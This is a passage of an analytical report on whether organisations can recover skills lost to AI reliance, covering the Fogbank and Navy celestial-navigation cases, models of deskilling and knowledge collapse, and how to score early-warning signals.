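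The denial is hard to reconcile with the agency's own plan, which set aside two years to relearn the process. But the critics are right that lost knowledge explains only part of the delay. The auditors note that the plant's late opening almost exactly matched the warhead's delay, so the agency might have met its deadline despite the lost knowledge if it had built the plant on time. Neither the $69 million nor the eight years from 2000 to 2008 therefore measures the effect of lost knowledge alone.

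The loss never became practically irreversible, because the Navy could wait. It kept the old warheads in service longer and replaced some of their ageing parts.

### Navigating by the stars again

A navigator can find a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The US Navy gradually stopped teaching this as satellite navigation took over. Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* dates the end of this teaching to 2000 at university officer-training units and 2006 at the Naval Academy. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, says the Academy ended its courses in 1998. Both Academy dates may be right if it cut the full course first and the remaining instruction later.

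The Navy had sensible reasons to stop teaching celestial navigation. Its new electronic charting system was complex, and the admiral in charge of training told the American broadcaster NPR, in an interview that LAist republished, that there was only so much time to teach officers. Satellites can also locate a ship to within yards, while a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles out, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*.

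The US Navy brought back training in celestial navigation because of the threat of cyberattacks. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), it had ended this training across the fleet in 2006, restored it for ships' navigators in 2011, and expected to start a course for enlisted sailors in autumn 2016. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in the summer of 2015.

Those lessons in celestial navigation lasted three hours. Ocean Navigator objected that they were only an introduction and left out the main work of a celestial navigator. One student told HeraldNet that the lessons taught the theory well, but that someone could spend a whole year learning to use a sextant at sea. The following July, legislators were still asking the Navy Secretary, in a U.S. Senate letter (2016), how the Navy would make sure that sailors learned celestial navigation.

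The Navy did not have to rediscover celestial navigation, because the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped requiring students to learn it. gCaptain describes how four of those students joined the destroyer USS Benfold for a patrol. By 2022 some naval crews were attempting much more than introductory exercises. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* describes a plan to bring the USS Essex back from deployment using a sextant, paper charts and hand calculations, without electronic aids.

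We can't infer from one ambitious voyage how many crews could do the same. To find out, the Navy would have to pick ships at random, switch off their electronic navigation, and compare the crews' estimated positions with the real ones.

### Whether surviving knowledge speeds recovery

These cases plausibly differ because organisations recover faster when the skill survives in some people, in records or at another institution.

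| Case | What had survived | How far it recovered | Time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft factories after strikes | Managers who kept building planes, and presumably most of the strikers | Costs returned to normal | Soon after the strike | Slightly higher costs for a while |
| Accounting firm | Old results, a skilled director, the supplier's consultants | Skills clearly improving | About two years | Consultants' fees and staff time, amount unknown |
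| Fogbank | A few records and a pilot plant | Acceptable material | About eight years | $69 million over budget |
| Celestial navigation at the Naval Academy | Another academy that still taught it | A basic introduction | About nine years after lessons stopped | Three hours of teaching per student |

The first three cases fit this explanation. The aircraft factories had kept the most and recovered fastest, while the weapons agency had kept the least and took longest. But the weapons agency, unlike the accountants, also had to build a plant, and it would have needed one even if all its original experts had stayed.

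The Navy's case fits less well. The Navy could have borrowed teachers and textbooks at any time, but it took most of the nine years to decide the skill was worth teaching again, and then gave it only three hours. Surviving knowledge made recovery possible, but the Navy recovered slowly because it had other things to teach. The accountants were under more pressure, because clients and the tax office were waiting for answers.

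"Recovery" also means something different in each row. Normal production costs are a much higher standard than an introductory course. A fairer comparison would follow similar organisations that lost the same ability, record what each had kept, and time how long each took to reach the same standard. As a start, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest comparing companies that used the same software, including some that have since dropped it.

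The cases suggest that records are most useful when people can check their work against them. The accountants had years of finished reports, so they could redo an old calculation and see at once whether they had it right. The Fogbank team had a harder time checking its work because the government no longer tested warheads underground, and the Navy had preferred Fogbank to a substitute because warheads containing it had passed such tests.

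A company that gives up an AI system would probably have plenty of old output too. It could use this to retrain staff if the output was correct and they could work out how each answer followed from the facts of the case. That is easier for a depreciation table, which follows from tax rules, than for a persuasive legal opinion. The company also couldn't count on its AI supplier for help. The Finnish firm's supplier employed people who understood asset accounting, but a company that sells a general-purpose model may not employ anyone who can do its customers' work.

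## Mathematical models of a point of no return

When they tried, the accounting firm, the weapons agency and the Navy all regained at least part of what they had lost. Several models published in 2026 suggest that recovery may not always be possible. In these models, reliance on AI can pass a point after which people keep losing capability, or shared knowledge, until almost none is left. Nobody has yet observed such a point in real life.

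### Two equations for skill and delegation

The most specific forecast comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Their model tracks two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is capability, the share of full skill that people have when they work alone. D is delegation, the share of tasks they hand to AI. The first equation gives the change in capability per unit of time:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

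The first term of the equation represents learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn slowly when they know very little (H + ε) or have little left to learn (1 − H). The learning rate α sets the overall speed, and ε, usually 0.01, lets people start from nothing, for example by going to school. The second term represents forgetting. People forget more if they delegate more, have more skill to lose, or have a higher forgetting rate β.

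With the paper's usual values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), people at 80% capability gain about 0.5 percentage points of capability per unit of time if they delegate a tenth of their work, but lose about 0.8 points if they delegate half.

The second equation gives the change in delegation:

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability on the same scale. The first part makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second part is social pressure, which depends on how much everyone else delegates (D̄) and how much that matters to people (δ).

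As long as K is below 1, a population can settle into either of two stable states, full capability with no delegation or no capability with full delegation. Two populations with the same AI can end up in opposite states because one started out more skilled.

### Where the 85% threshold comes from

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI ability.

| AI ability (K) | Average capability at the end |
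|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the model, human capability falls most steeply when the AI has about 85% of human ability. This point is called the critical threshold, and changing the model's settings moved it between about 82% and 92%.

In the equations, the skilled state stays stable until the AI fully matches people at K = 1, so 0.85 is not a threshold. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse in the simulations to random variation, which pushes some simulated people towards the dependent state. Starting capability probably matters too, because the simulated people begin at about 0.8, and an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. In another of the paper's calculations, people start at 0.95, and their capability stays near 1 until the AI reaches 1. The tipping point may therefore depend less on AI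 reaching a fixed level than on AI overtaking a particular group, in which case beginners would be at risk long before experts.

### How long recovery takes

Park and colleagues claim that collapse is practically irreversible even if the AI disappears. They estimate that people would need about 2,000 units of time to get from no capability back to half, and say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. However, their equation gives a much shorter recovery time.

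If nobody delegates, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears, which leaves:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving this gives the time people need to get from zero to a capability of h:

time = ln[((h + ε) ÷ (1 − h)) ÷ ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

When ε is 0.01, they need about 4.6/α units to reach half and 6.7/α units to reach 90%. At the usual learning rate of α = 0.05, that is about 92 and 135 units.

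The figure of 2,000 is 1 ÷ (αε), which assumes that people keep learning at their initial speed. But people in this model learn faster as they learn more, and at 10% capability they learn about ten times as fast as at zero. The paper's simulations also contradict the 2,000 figure. When ε was 25 times smaller, recovery took only 2.8 times as long (77.8 units instead of 28.0), while 1 ÷ (αε) implies it would take 25 times as long.

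At the usual forgetting rate, recovery is faster than the loss. People who delegate everything take about 150 units of time to fall from 90% capability to 1%, and would take about 121 to get back without AI. If the loss took a decade, recovery would take about eight years.

The paper also fits a much lower learning rate, 0.013, to school test scores. If one time unit is a year, that rate does give a recovery time of centuries. But the forgetting rate from the same fit is so low that people would lose only about 4% of their capability in a decade of total delegation.

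The simulations have no defined unit of time, so 92 units could be less than two years if they are weeks, or nearly eight years if they are months. Eight years could be far too long for a hospital or a power company, so a loss could be practically irreversible even with the corrected formula.

Experienced people may also recover faster than the model predicts, because it leaves out relearning savings, the tendency to relearn a skill faster than one first learned it. In the model, a surgeon who has fallen to 10% capability and a student who has just reached 10% learn at the same speed, because H measures only current capability. The model therefore describes never-skilling better than deskilling.

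### What keeps people from recovering

People in the model recover when the AI is removed, so the collapsed state must depend on the AI remaining available. People with no skill perform worse than the AI, so they delegate, and those who delegate everything get no practice.

Suppose the AI's capability is 0.9, and people who have lost all their skill cut their delegation to 1% of tasks but remain free to use the AI. With the usual settings, they are delegating half their work again after about nine time units, before their capability has reached 1%. To escape, they would have to keep practising until they were better than the AI, which would take about 135 time units. If the AI were as good as the best human, they would gradually start delegating to it again as soon as they were allowed to.

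The model therefore mainly describes a problem of incentives, as with the publisher that could rebuild its translation department but wouldn't pay to. A rule requiring practice could get people out of the collapsed state. A very long outage could too, but it would do a lot of damage first.

Related models also attribute the danger to this loop. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) attributes the risk to immediate gains reducing practice, and suggests limiting people's reliance early on. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's capability declines towards zero if it is below a minimum level, even though a high-capability state still exists.

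### Forced practice

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. With an AI at 0.9, capability ended at 0.16 without the rule, 0.22 with 10% practice, 0.31 with 20%, 0.42 with 30% and 0.53 with 40%.

They emphasise that practising 20% of the time, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. That is correct, but it still leaves people with less than two fifths of their original capability. Practising two days a week preserves only about two thirds.

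Unreliable AI helped in a similar way. Capability ended at 0.13 when the AI never failed and at 0.35 when it failed a quarter of the time. The model includes the practice people get from failures but not the harm the failures cause, so the result supports planned AI-off drills more than it supports unreliable AI.

The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper appears to report different results for the same conditions. A supplementary run with an AI at 0.9 that fails 5% of the time ends near 0.35, while the main text gives 0.16.

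### Fitting the model to real losses

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues used four studies of the kind described earlier.

| Skill | What researchers found | How the model treats it | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | Chatbot users scored 17% lower than pupils without AI | 17% loss in 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | Unaided adenoma detection fell by 21% | 21% loss in 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
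| Navigation | GPS use and change in spatial memory had a correlation of −0.68 | 30% loss in 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task | 38% loss in 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single measured change, so the model would have fitted any loss perfectly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but see value in the same equations working for four skills. They also say the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the colonoscopy rate is more than 40 times the flying rate.

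The individual figures also don't measure how much skill people lost. The pupils' lower scores are evidence of never-skilling, not of forgetting. The drivers' figure is a correlation, which shows how closely two things vary together but not how far either has fallen, so their spatial memory could have declined by 3% or by 60%. The pilots' figure is a failure rate, and a small decline in skill could have made 38% of them fail if most had been only just good enough to pass. Park and colleagues assume that nearly all the pilots could once do the task, but the simulator study described earlier had no previous scores to confirm this.

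If doctors kept losing skill at the colonoscopy rate, they would lose nearly two thirds of it in a year, which is also implausible. The Norwegian trial found no sign of a loss on that scale.

The most impressive fit is to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues use internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and their three-parameter model accounts for 94.6% of the variation across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the model presumably has to start each country at its own score. Countries that do well in one round tend to do well in the next, so these starting scores alone could explain much of the fit.

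PISA scores also provide little evidence about a collapse. The OECD average fell from 500 to 472, or from 0.64 to 0.60 on the model's scale, which is still far from the dependent state. Each round tests a new group of pupils, so the scores can't show whether any individual has lost a skill. Park and colleagues accept that the pandemic, changes to the curriculum and other trends may have contributed to the decline.

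Mathematics scores have fallen further since then. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an average of 463, nine points lower than in 2022. Science scores did not change, which counts against the idea that technology is eroding pupils' abilities in general. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who used AI for schoolwork such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points lower in science than non-users, but pupils who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. Weaker pupils may simply be more likely to ask AI for help with schoolwork.

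### A threshold that AI has already passed

Park and colleagues describe their threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". People can already check the hypothesis, because by their measure AI passed the threshold in 2023. They divided AI scores by human experts' scores on four tests, which covered general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. A less generous estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83, but GPT-4o was at 0.94 by May 2024.

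If the model is right, people who have delegated most of a task since then should be getting much worse at it. Studies so far have found smaller losses or none, but few followed anyone for more than a few months. The real threshold may also have come later, because AI can do better on an exam than in a job, as Park and colleagues note. A fair test would need a forecast, such as how far the unaided performance of a particular group of programmers should fall by the end of 2028. Otherwise, someone could always explain the absence of a collapse by saying that too little time had passed.

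### When shared knowledge runs down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a community loses shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who puts effort into a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, which can help other doctors later. But the doctor's own reward comes from treating the patient. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors learn less about the disease as a result.

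General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. The model combines these effects in one formula:

1 ÷ knowledge next period = 1 ÷ (knowledge now + what effort adds) + how much the world changes

Suppose the last term is 0.1. If people's effort adds 5 each period, knowledge settles at 5. If AI reduces that contribution to 1, knowledge settles at about 2.7. A one-off drop in effort lowers knowledge without destroying it. Knowledge collapses only if people also make less effort as it shrinks. In the model they do, because the details of a case are useless to someone who doesn't understand the disease.

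Collapse becomes a self-reinforcing trap only if people respond very strongly to incentives. The elasticity of effort must be above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%. With an elasticity of 5, halving the reward would cut effort by 97%. Even then, collapse is certain only if the AI is accurate enough. With a less accurate AI, a community keeps its knowledge if it starts with enough and loses it otherwise. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but without a sudden collapse.

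Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could restore knowledge by temporarily suspending AI advice and then permanently limiting its accuracy. This works only if the community still has a minimum amount of knowledge. Below that, knowledge keeps shrinking even without AI, so this model has a truer point of no return than Park's. The model is hard to reconcile with history, though, because people built up medicine and engineering from very little. People's effort in those fields may never have been elastic enough for a collapse.

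Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical" and don't estimate the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the elasticity the most important thing to measure. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect. They also object that AI adds nothing to general knowledge in the basic model, although AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures clearly have added to it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension, where the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none.

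Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and doesn't overlap with the next. The model therefore has no older experts who keep working on hard cases out of habit or interest and teach younger colleagues. Robbins argues that including such people would change the model's main stability results. That seems plausible, but if these experts retire without successors, they might only delay the collapse.

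The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. However, some programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats or company websites.

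### Telling a threshold from a steady decline

Measuring unaided performance once before AI is introduced and once after can't reveal a threshold, because a steady decline could produce the same two scores. Researchers would need to measure it several times. If a team's scores go from 80 to 76, 72 and 68, the decline looks steady. A team whose scores go from 80 to 78, 72 and 50 might have crossed a threshold, but it might also have received a better AI or started delegating more, so researchers would have to record changes in the AI and in how much the team delegates.

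A better test for a threshold would be to compare teams that use the same AI but start with different skill levels. If there is a threshold, the stronger teams should keep their skills and the weaker ones should lose most of theirs. If there isn't, all the teams should drift towards a similar level. Researchers would have to report each team's score separately, because an average of 50 could mean that every team scored 50 or that half scored 90 and half scored 10.

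The tests should also include unfamiliar problems. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who rely on AI may do acceptable work while their tasks stay familiar, and that their loss of capability may become visible only when the tasks change.

Researchers could test the claims about recovery by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for several months. Park and colleagues predict that teams below the threshold would barely improve, but their equation implies a slow start followed by faster progress. Research on relearning suggests that people who once had the skill would improve quickly from the first day. The researchers could then return the AI and make its use optional. If the teams that had regained their skill kept it, while similar teams that had never stopped using AI stayed at a low level, that would be good evidence for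 two stable states. If all the teams ended up at the same level, there would be no sign of a threshold.

For shared knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that adopt AI at different times and tracking how much each contributes in public. They would separately count people who stop contributing and people who contribute less, because they expect those who stop to matter more for a collapse. Unlike more optimistic accounts, the model also predicts that the AI's own advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped adding to general knowledge. If the advice stays good for long enough in those fields, the model is probably wrong about them.

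## What makes a signal a reliable early warning

A warning is useful if it comes early enough for an organisation to act and is right often enough for people to take it seriously, even if the organisation doesn't know whether it faces a sudden collapse or a steady decline. Economists and ecologists have worked for decades on making warnings earlier and more accurate. Their experience is the best guide available, because nobody appears to have checked a warning signal for AI-related skill loss against what later happened.

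### Early enough to act

A leading indicator changes before the event people care about, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. In the invented country running short of dam engineers, a fall in the number of trainees would be a leading indicator of the shortage. The number of engineers who can assess a dam without AI would be a coincident indicator, and a backlog of overdue inspections would be a lagging one.

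Lead time is the interval between a signal and the event it warns of. For skill loss, a signal is useful only if:

lead time > time to decide + time to find the money + time to complete the recovery

To avoid a shortage, the country had to start training more engineers by year 7.5. If the government first needs a year to decide and another to find the money, the warning has to come by year 5.5. A warning in year 8 would be too late, even if it were accurate.

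Bank regulators face similar delays. Drehmann and Juselius (2012) argue in *Improving EWIs for banking crises* that a signal should arrive at least a year and a half to two years before a crisis. Data arrive late, officials watch a trend for a while before acting, and banks then get a year to comply with higher capital requirements. But a signal that arrives more than about five years ahead may also fail, because booms are popular and officials who try to restrain one too soon lose political support. Similarly, a company whose output is rising because of AI may be reluctant to pay for its staff to practice without it.

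The IMF (2009) points out that nobody can foresee what will trigger a particular financial crisis, and recommends looking for the weaknesses without which a crisis is unlikely. Similarly, testing a company's staff can't predict when an AI outage will happen, but it might show that they would need longer to recover from one than the work can wait.

### How economists score a signal

In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed what economists now call the signals approach. They tracked figures such as a country's exports and output. When one passed a threshold, they counted it as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months.

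*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) scores signals by sorting every month in a country's history into one of four groups.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: correct warning | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: missed warning | D: correct silence |

The score compares how often the indicator gives a signal in quiet times with how often it does so before a crisis:

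noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

A ratio of 0 means no false alarms, and a ratio of 1 means the signal is no more common before a crisis than at any other time. Researchers try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest ratio. They set the threshold relative to each country's own history, so a smaller fall in exports counts as a signal in Thailand than in Mexico. A company could likewise compare each team with its own past scores instead of using one pass mark for all teams.

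The best indicator depends on whether missed crises or false alarms matter more. In Edison's sample of 28 countries, an overvalued exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio but ranked only 15th by the share of crises for which it gave at least one advance signal. Weak export growth did much better, signaling 72% of crises in advance. Edison's warning system often missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and Edison recommends using it only alongside ordinary monitoring of a country's economy.

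Scores based on past data can also overstate how well a signal predicts crises. *Predicting Financial Crises* notes that the signals approach can't by itself distinguish real predictive power from a lucky fit to old data, and proposes a statistical test that can. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) found in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* that warnings got worse when they relied on forecasts of the indicators, as real-time warnings would have to.

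Thresholds for skill loss are harder to set because researchers have yet to document a single practically irreversible loss caused by AI, whereas Edison had 91 crises to work from. Even a few cases wouldn't be enough. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann's *Early warning indicators of banking crises* describes a measure of excess credit in Britain, which had two banking crises in the period studied. With the threshold at 9 points, the measure gave warning of both crises, but above 11.5 points it missed one, and its success rate fell from 100% to 50%.

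### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 organisations are heading for an irreversible loss of skill, and that a signal flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of its warnings would be correct. It would also miss 10 of the 50 organisations.

This signal has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.125 (10% ÷ 80%), which is better than the 0.26 of Edison's best indicator. Yet about half of that indicator's signals were right, a higher share than in this example, because the base rate (how common the event is) was higher. Up to a quarter of the months in Edison's data fell within two years before a crisis, while only 5% of the organisations in this example are in trouble. If just ten of the 1,000 were in trouble, the same signal would give eight correct warnings and 99 false alarms, so only 7% of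 its warnings would be right.

A signal that is usually wrong can still be useful. If responding to an alarm always prevents the loss, responding to all 135 is worthwhile as long as a loss costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a response. The first response can also be cheap, such as a second test. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, 32 correct warnings and about ten false alarms remain, so roughly three quarters of the remaining warnings are right. However, using both tests this way misses 18 of the 50 organisations in trouble.

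Drehmann and Juselius show that someone with a useless signal should either always act or never act, whichever would do less harm. Minimum capital requirements are an example of always acting, because they apply to every bank whether or not it shows signs of trouble. Requiring all staff to practise regularly without AI would work the same way, and might make sense if nobody can find a good enough signal.

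When warnings work, a signal's accuracy is harder to measure. If 40 organisations receive correct warnings and 20 of them retrain their staff in time, those 20 never suffer the loss. A simple count treats their warnings as false alarms, which halves the signal's apparent accuracy to 15%. To correct for this, researchers would have to record who acted on a warning, and ideally compare them with similar organisations that did not act.

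### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists have looked for signals that don't depend on a record of past collapses. The best known is critical slowing down. Near some tipping points, a system takes longer and longer to return to normal after a small disturbance (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*).

Suppose a team's weekly score drops whenever something disrupts its work, such as a colleague's illness. A healthy team recovers half of the remaining drop each week, so only 6% of the original drop is left after four weeks. A team near a tipping point recovers a tenth each week, so 66% is left after the same period.

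Someone who sees only the weekly scores could still notice the difference. In the slower team, one bad week tends to follow another, so the correlation between one week's score and the next (the autocorrelation) is 0.9 instead of 0.5. New disruptions also arrive before the old ones have worn off, so the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average, is about four times as large.

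In Park and colleagues' model of skill and delegation, highly skilled people who briefly delegate more than usual take four times as long to return to working alone if the AI has 95% of human ability than if it has 80%.

Real organisations may not behave like the model. Fang and colleagues explain that slower recovery from disruption is a sign of tipping points that a system approaches gradually, as slow changes weaken its stable state. It needn't appear before a collapse caused by a random shock or by conditions changing too fast. A company that dismisses its last three experts loses their skill without any earlier change in how quickly they recovered from disruption.

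The pattern can also appear when no collapse is coming. Kefi (2013) found that slowing down generally occurs when a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbances, whether or not the change ahead is catastrophic. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) adds that some kinds of random variation can resemble the signal. For example, a team's scores might become more erratic because its customers started sending more varied cases.

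### What happened with honeybees

The signal can be hard to use even with plentiful data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) simulated a honeybee colony whose bees were dying at a rising rate. Theory predicts slowing down in this case, but a year of simulated data gave no lasting, statistically significant warning, even with ten measurements a day. In much longer simulations, the warning took about 1,600 days to become detectable.

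The researchers then examined ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and eventually collapsed, and five had received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in hives that survived.

The researchers scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the frequent readings, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the result is a reason to check whether a team's average unaided score is falling before trying more complex indicators.

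A company that tests its staff once a year has only five scores after five years, which are too few to estimate the correlation between one score and the next, let alone to tell whether that correlation is rising. Weekly tests would provide more data, but the practice they give staff might prevent the loss.

### The trouble with studying only failures

Researchers often test warning signs on systems that have already collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why this can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations in an environment that never got worse, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. In 266 of the simulations, the population died out anyway, by chance.

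Many of those 266 populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation shortly before they went extinct. A population dies out by chance only after several bad periods in a row, and such a run looks much like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the extinct populations would conclude that the warning signs worked, even though the populations had been stable until the bad periods began.

The Finnish accounting firm and the weapons agency that struggled to remake Fogbank are known cases because something went wrong. Staff at the accounting firm had stopped checking the software's results years before anyone noticed the missing work, but many other firms may have stopped checking similar software and never had a problem. To learn whether this is a warning sign, researchers would have to choose a group of firms before knowing what would happen to them, then follow all of them. Boettiger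 and Hastings note that experiments repeated on many similar systems entirely avoid the error of selecting cases by their outcome.

### Timing recovery directly

A company could cause a small disruption itself and time the recovery. It might switch off the AI for two weeks each year, give staff a representative set of cases, and count the days until they reach an acceptable standard. If this takes two days one year, four the next and seven the year after, recovery is getting slower, even though staff still reach the standard each time. This proposal is untested, and no published study appears to have checked whether slower recovery after an AI-off period predicts a later irreversible loss.

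The main advantage is that the company would directly measure the recovery time it needs to know. A payroll team that can tolerate a week's interruption is safe if recovery takes two days but has no margin if it takes seven.

Critical slowing down supports treating slower recovery as a warning sign only by analogy, because the theory concerns small disturbances under otherwise stable conditions, and removing the AI changes those conditions. Recovery might also take longer because the cases were harder or the manual forms were out of date. A drill also gives people practice, so the company would need to test different but comparable staff each time. If staff are still struggling when the two-week drill ends, the company learns only that recovery takes more than two weeks, though that would be enough of a warning for the payroll team.

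### When people are rewarded for the score

A measure can stop working once people gain from a good score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example promises managers a bonus if their assessors settle 20 claims a day in an AI-off drill. The company wants managers to earn it by giving everyone regular practice, but it is easier to hold the drill in a week of simple claims, send only the best assessors, or overlook assessors who consult a chatbot on their phones. The score might then reach 20 while the typical assessor can still settle only 14.

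Before the bonus, the score was a reasonable guide to capability because nobody had a reason to raise their score without becoming more capable. A penalty for low scores would cause the same problem as the bonus. Even without a bonus, many programmers in the pilots for the Trio experiment used AI after being told not to.

The company could make cheating harder by having someone outside the team pick the staff and cases at random, give them little notice, and mark the results. It could also leave the scores out of decisions about pay. Managers would then have less to gain from hiding a decline, but also less reason to fix it.

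### Scoring Gartner's forecast

Forecasts of skill loss need scoring as well. *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, an article by the business research firm Gartner, predicts that by 2030 half of enterprises will have "irreversible skill shortages" in two or more critical job roles. It attributes the shortages to unchecked automation, declining accuracy of generative AI and wage suppression. The article doesn't define its main terms, so two people could look at the same companies in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecast came true. The table lists suggested definitions that would settle such a disagreement.

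| Gartner's wording | What is unclear | A version someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Half of enterprises | Their size and location | At least 500 of 1,000 randomly chosen companies with over 500 staff, in named countries |
| By 2030 | The start or end of the year | On 31 December 2030 |
| Critical job roles | Who decides, and when | Roles that each company lists in advance, with the longest interruption it could tolerate in each |
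| Skill shortages | Unfilled posts, or staff who can't do the work | Too few staff pass an unaided test to keep the work going |
| Irreversible | Impossible to reverse, or just too slow | Hiring and retraining would take longer than the tolerable interruption |
| Because of the three causes | Whether all three are necessary, and how to rule out others | Shortages grow more in roles that rely heavily on AI than in similar roles that don't |

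The definition of "irreversible" matters most. If it means that a company can never recover the skill, nobody could confirm the forecast in 2030, because a company that seemed stuck might recover in 2035. The practical definition, that replacing the skill takes longer than the company can manage without it, avoids this problem but may make the forecast too easy to fulfil. Gartner says senior posts in software, recruiting and law already often take 12 to 18 months to fill. A company that can manage without a senior developer for only six months could count as having an irreversible shortage today, with or without AI. Someone would first have to measure how many companies already meet the definition, because if 45% did, reaching 50% would be unremarkable.

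The true figure would also affect how much to trust an alarm. If half of the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example were heading for an irreversible loss, the same signal would give 400 correct warnings and 50 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms would be right instead of 30%.

Gartner doesn't say how confident it is in its forecast. If it gave a probability, anyone could score the forecast by squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance would score 0.49, and one who gave it 20% would score 0.04. A single result could still be luck, so yearly forecasts for the same 1,000 companies, starting with 2027, would be a fairer test. They would also show much sooner whether the trend was on course.

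## Which signals would appear first

Changes in practice and training should appear first, followed by falling unaided performance and then by the removal of alternatives to AI. Skills fade through disuse only after people stop practising them, and an organisation usually gets rid of its manual procedures only after it is used to working with AI. The order is an inference from research on forgetting and from a few cases, such as the Finnish accounting firm. No study has followed an organisation through the whole sequence.

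The table lists eleven candidate signals in that order. The lead times are rough guesses at how long an organisation would have before its loss became practically irreversible.

| Signal | Data source | Likely lead time | Main false alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Early* | | | | |
| Fewer hours of unaided practice | AI usage logs, work records | 1 to 5 years | Staff still practise enough | Indirect |
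| Fewer trainees doing whole tasks | Training records | 3 to 10 years | The job needs fewer people | Indirect |
| People overestimating their unaided skill | Predicted and actual test scores | Up to 3 years | They misjudged it before AI too | Mixed |
| Fewer planted AI errors caught | Errors inserted into AI output | 1 to 3 years | The errors got harder | Good for the method, none for the trend |
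| *Middle* | | | | |
| Falling unaided performance | Repeated tests without AI | 6 months to 2 years | The cases got harder | One disputed field study |
| Longer recovery in AI-off drills | Successive drills | 6 months to 2 years | Manual forms are out of date | None |
| Fewer people able to teach or examine | A register of qualified staff | 1 to 5 years | Outside teachers are available | A few cases |
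| *Late* | | | | |
| Too few unaided staff for basic service | Test results, minimum staffing | Little or none | The minimum is too high | None |
| Manual procedures, tools and budgets removed | Budgets, software licences | Months | Another backup exists | A few cases |
| Contracts with no workable exit | Contract terms, trial transfers | Months to years | Another supplier could take over | None |
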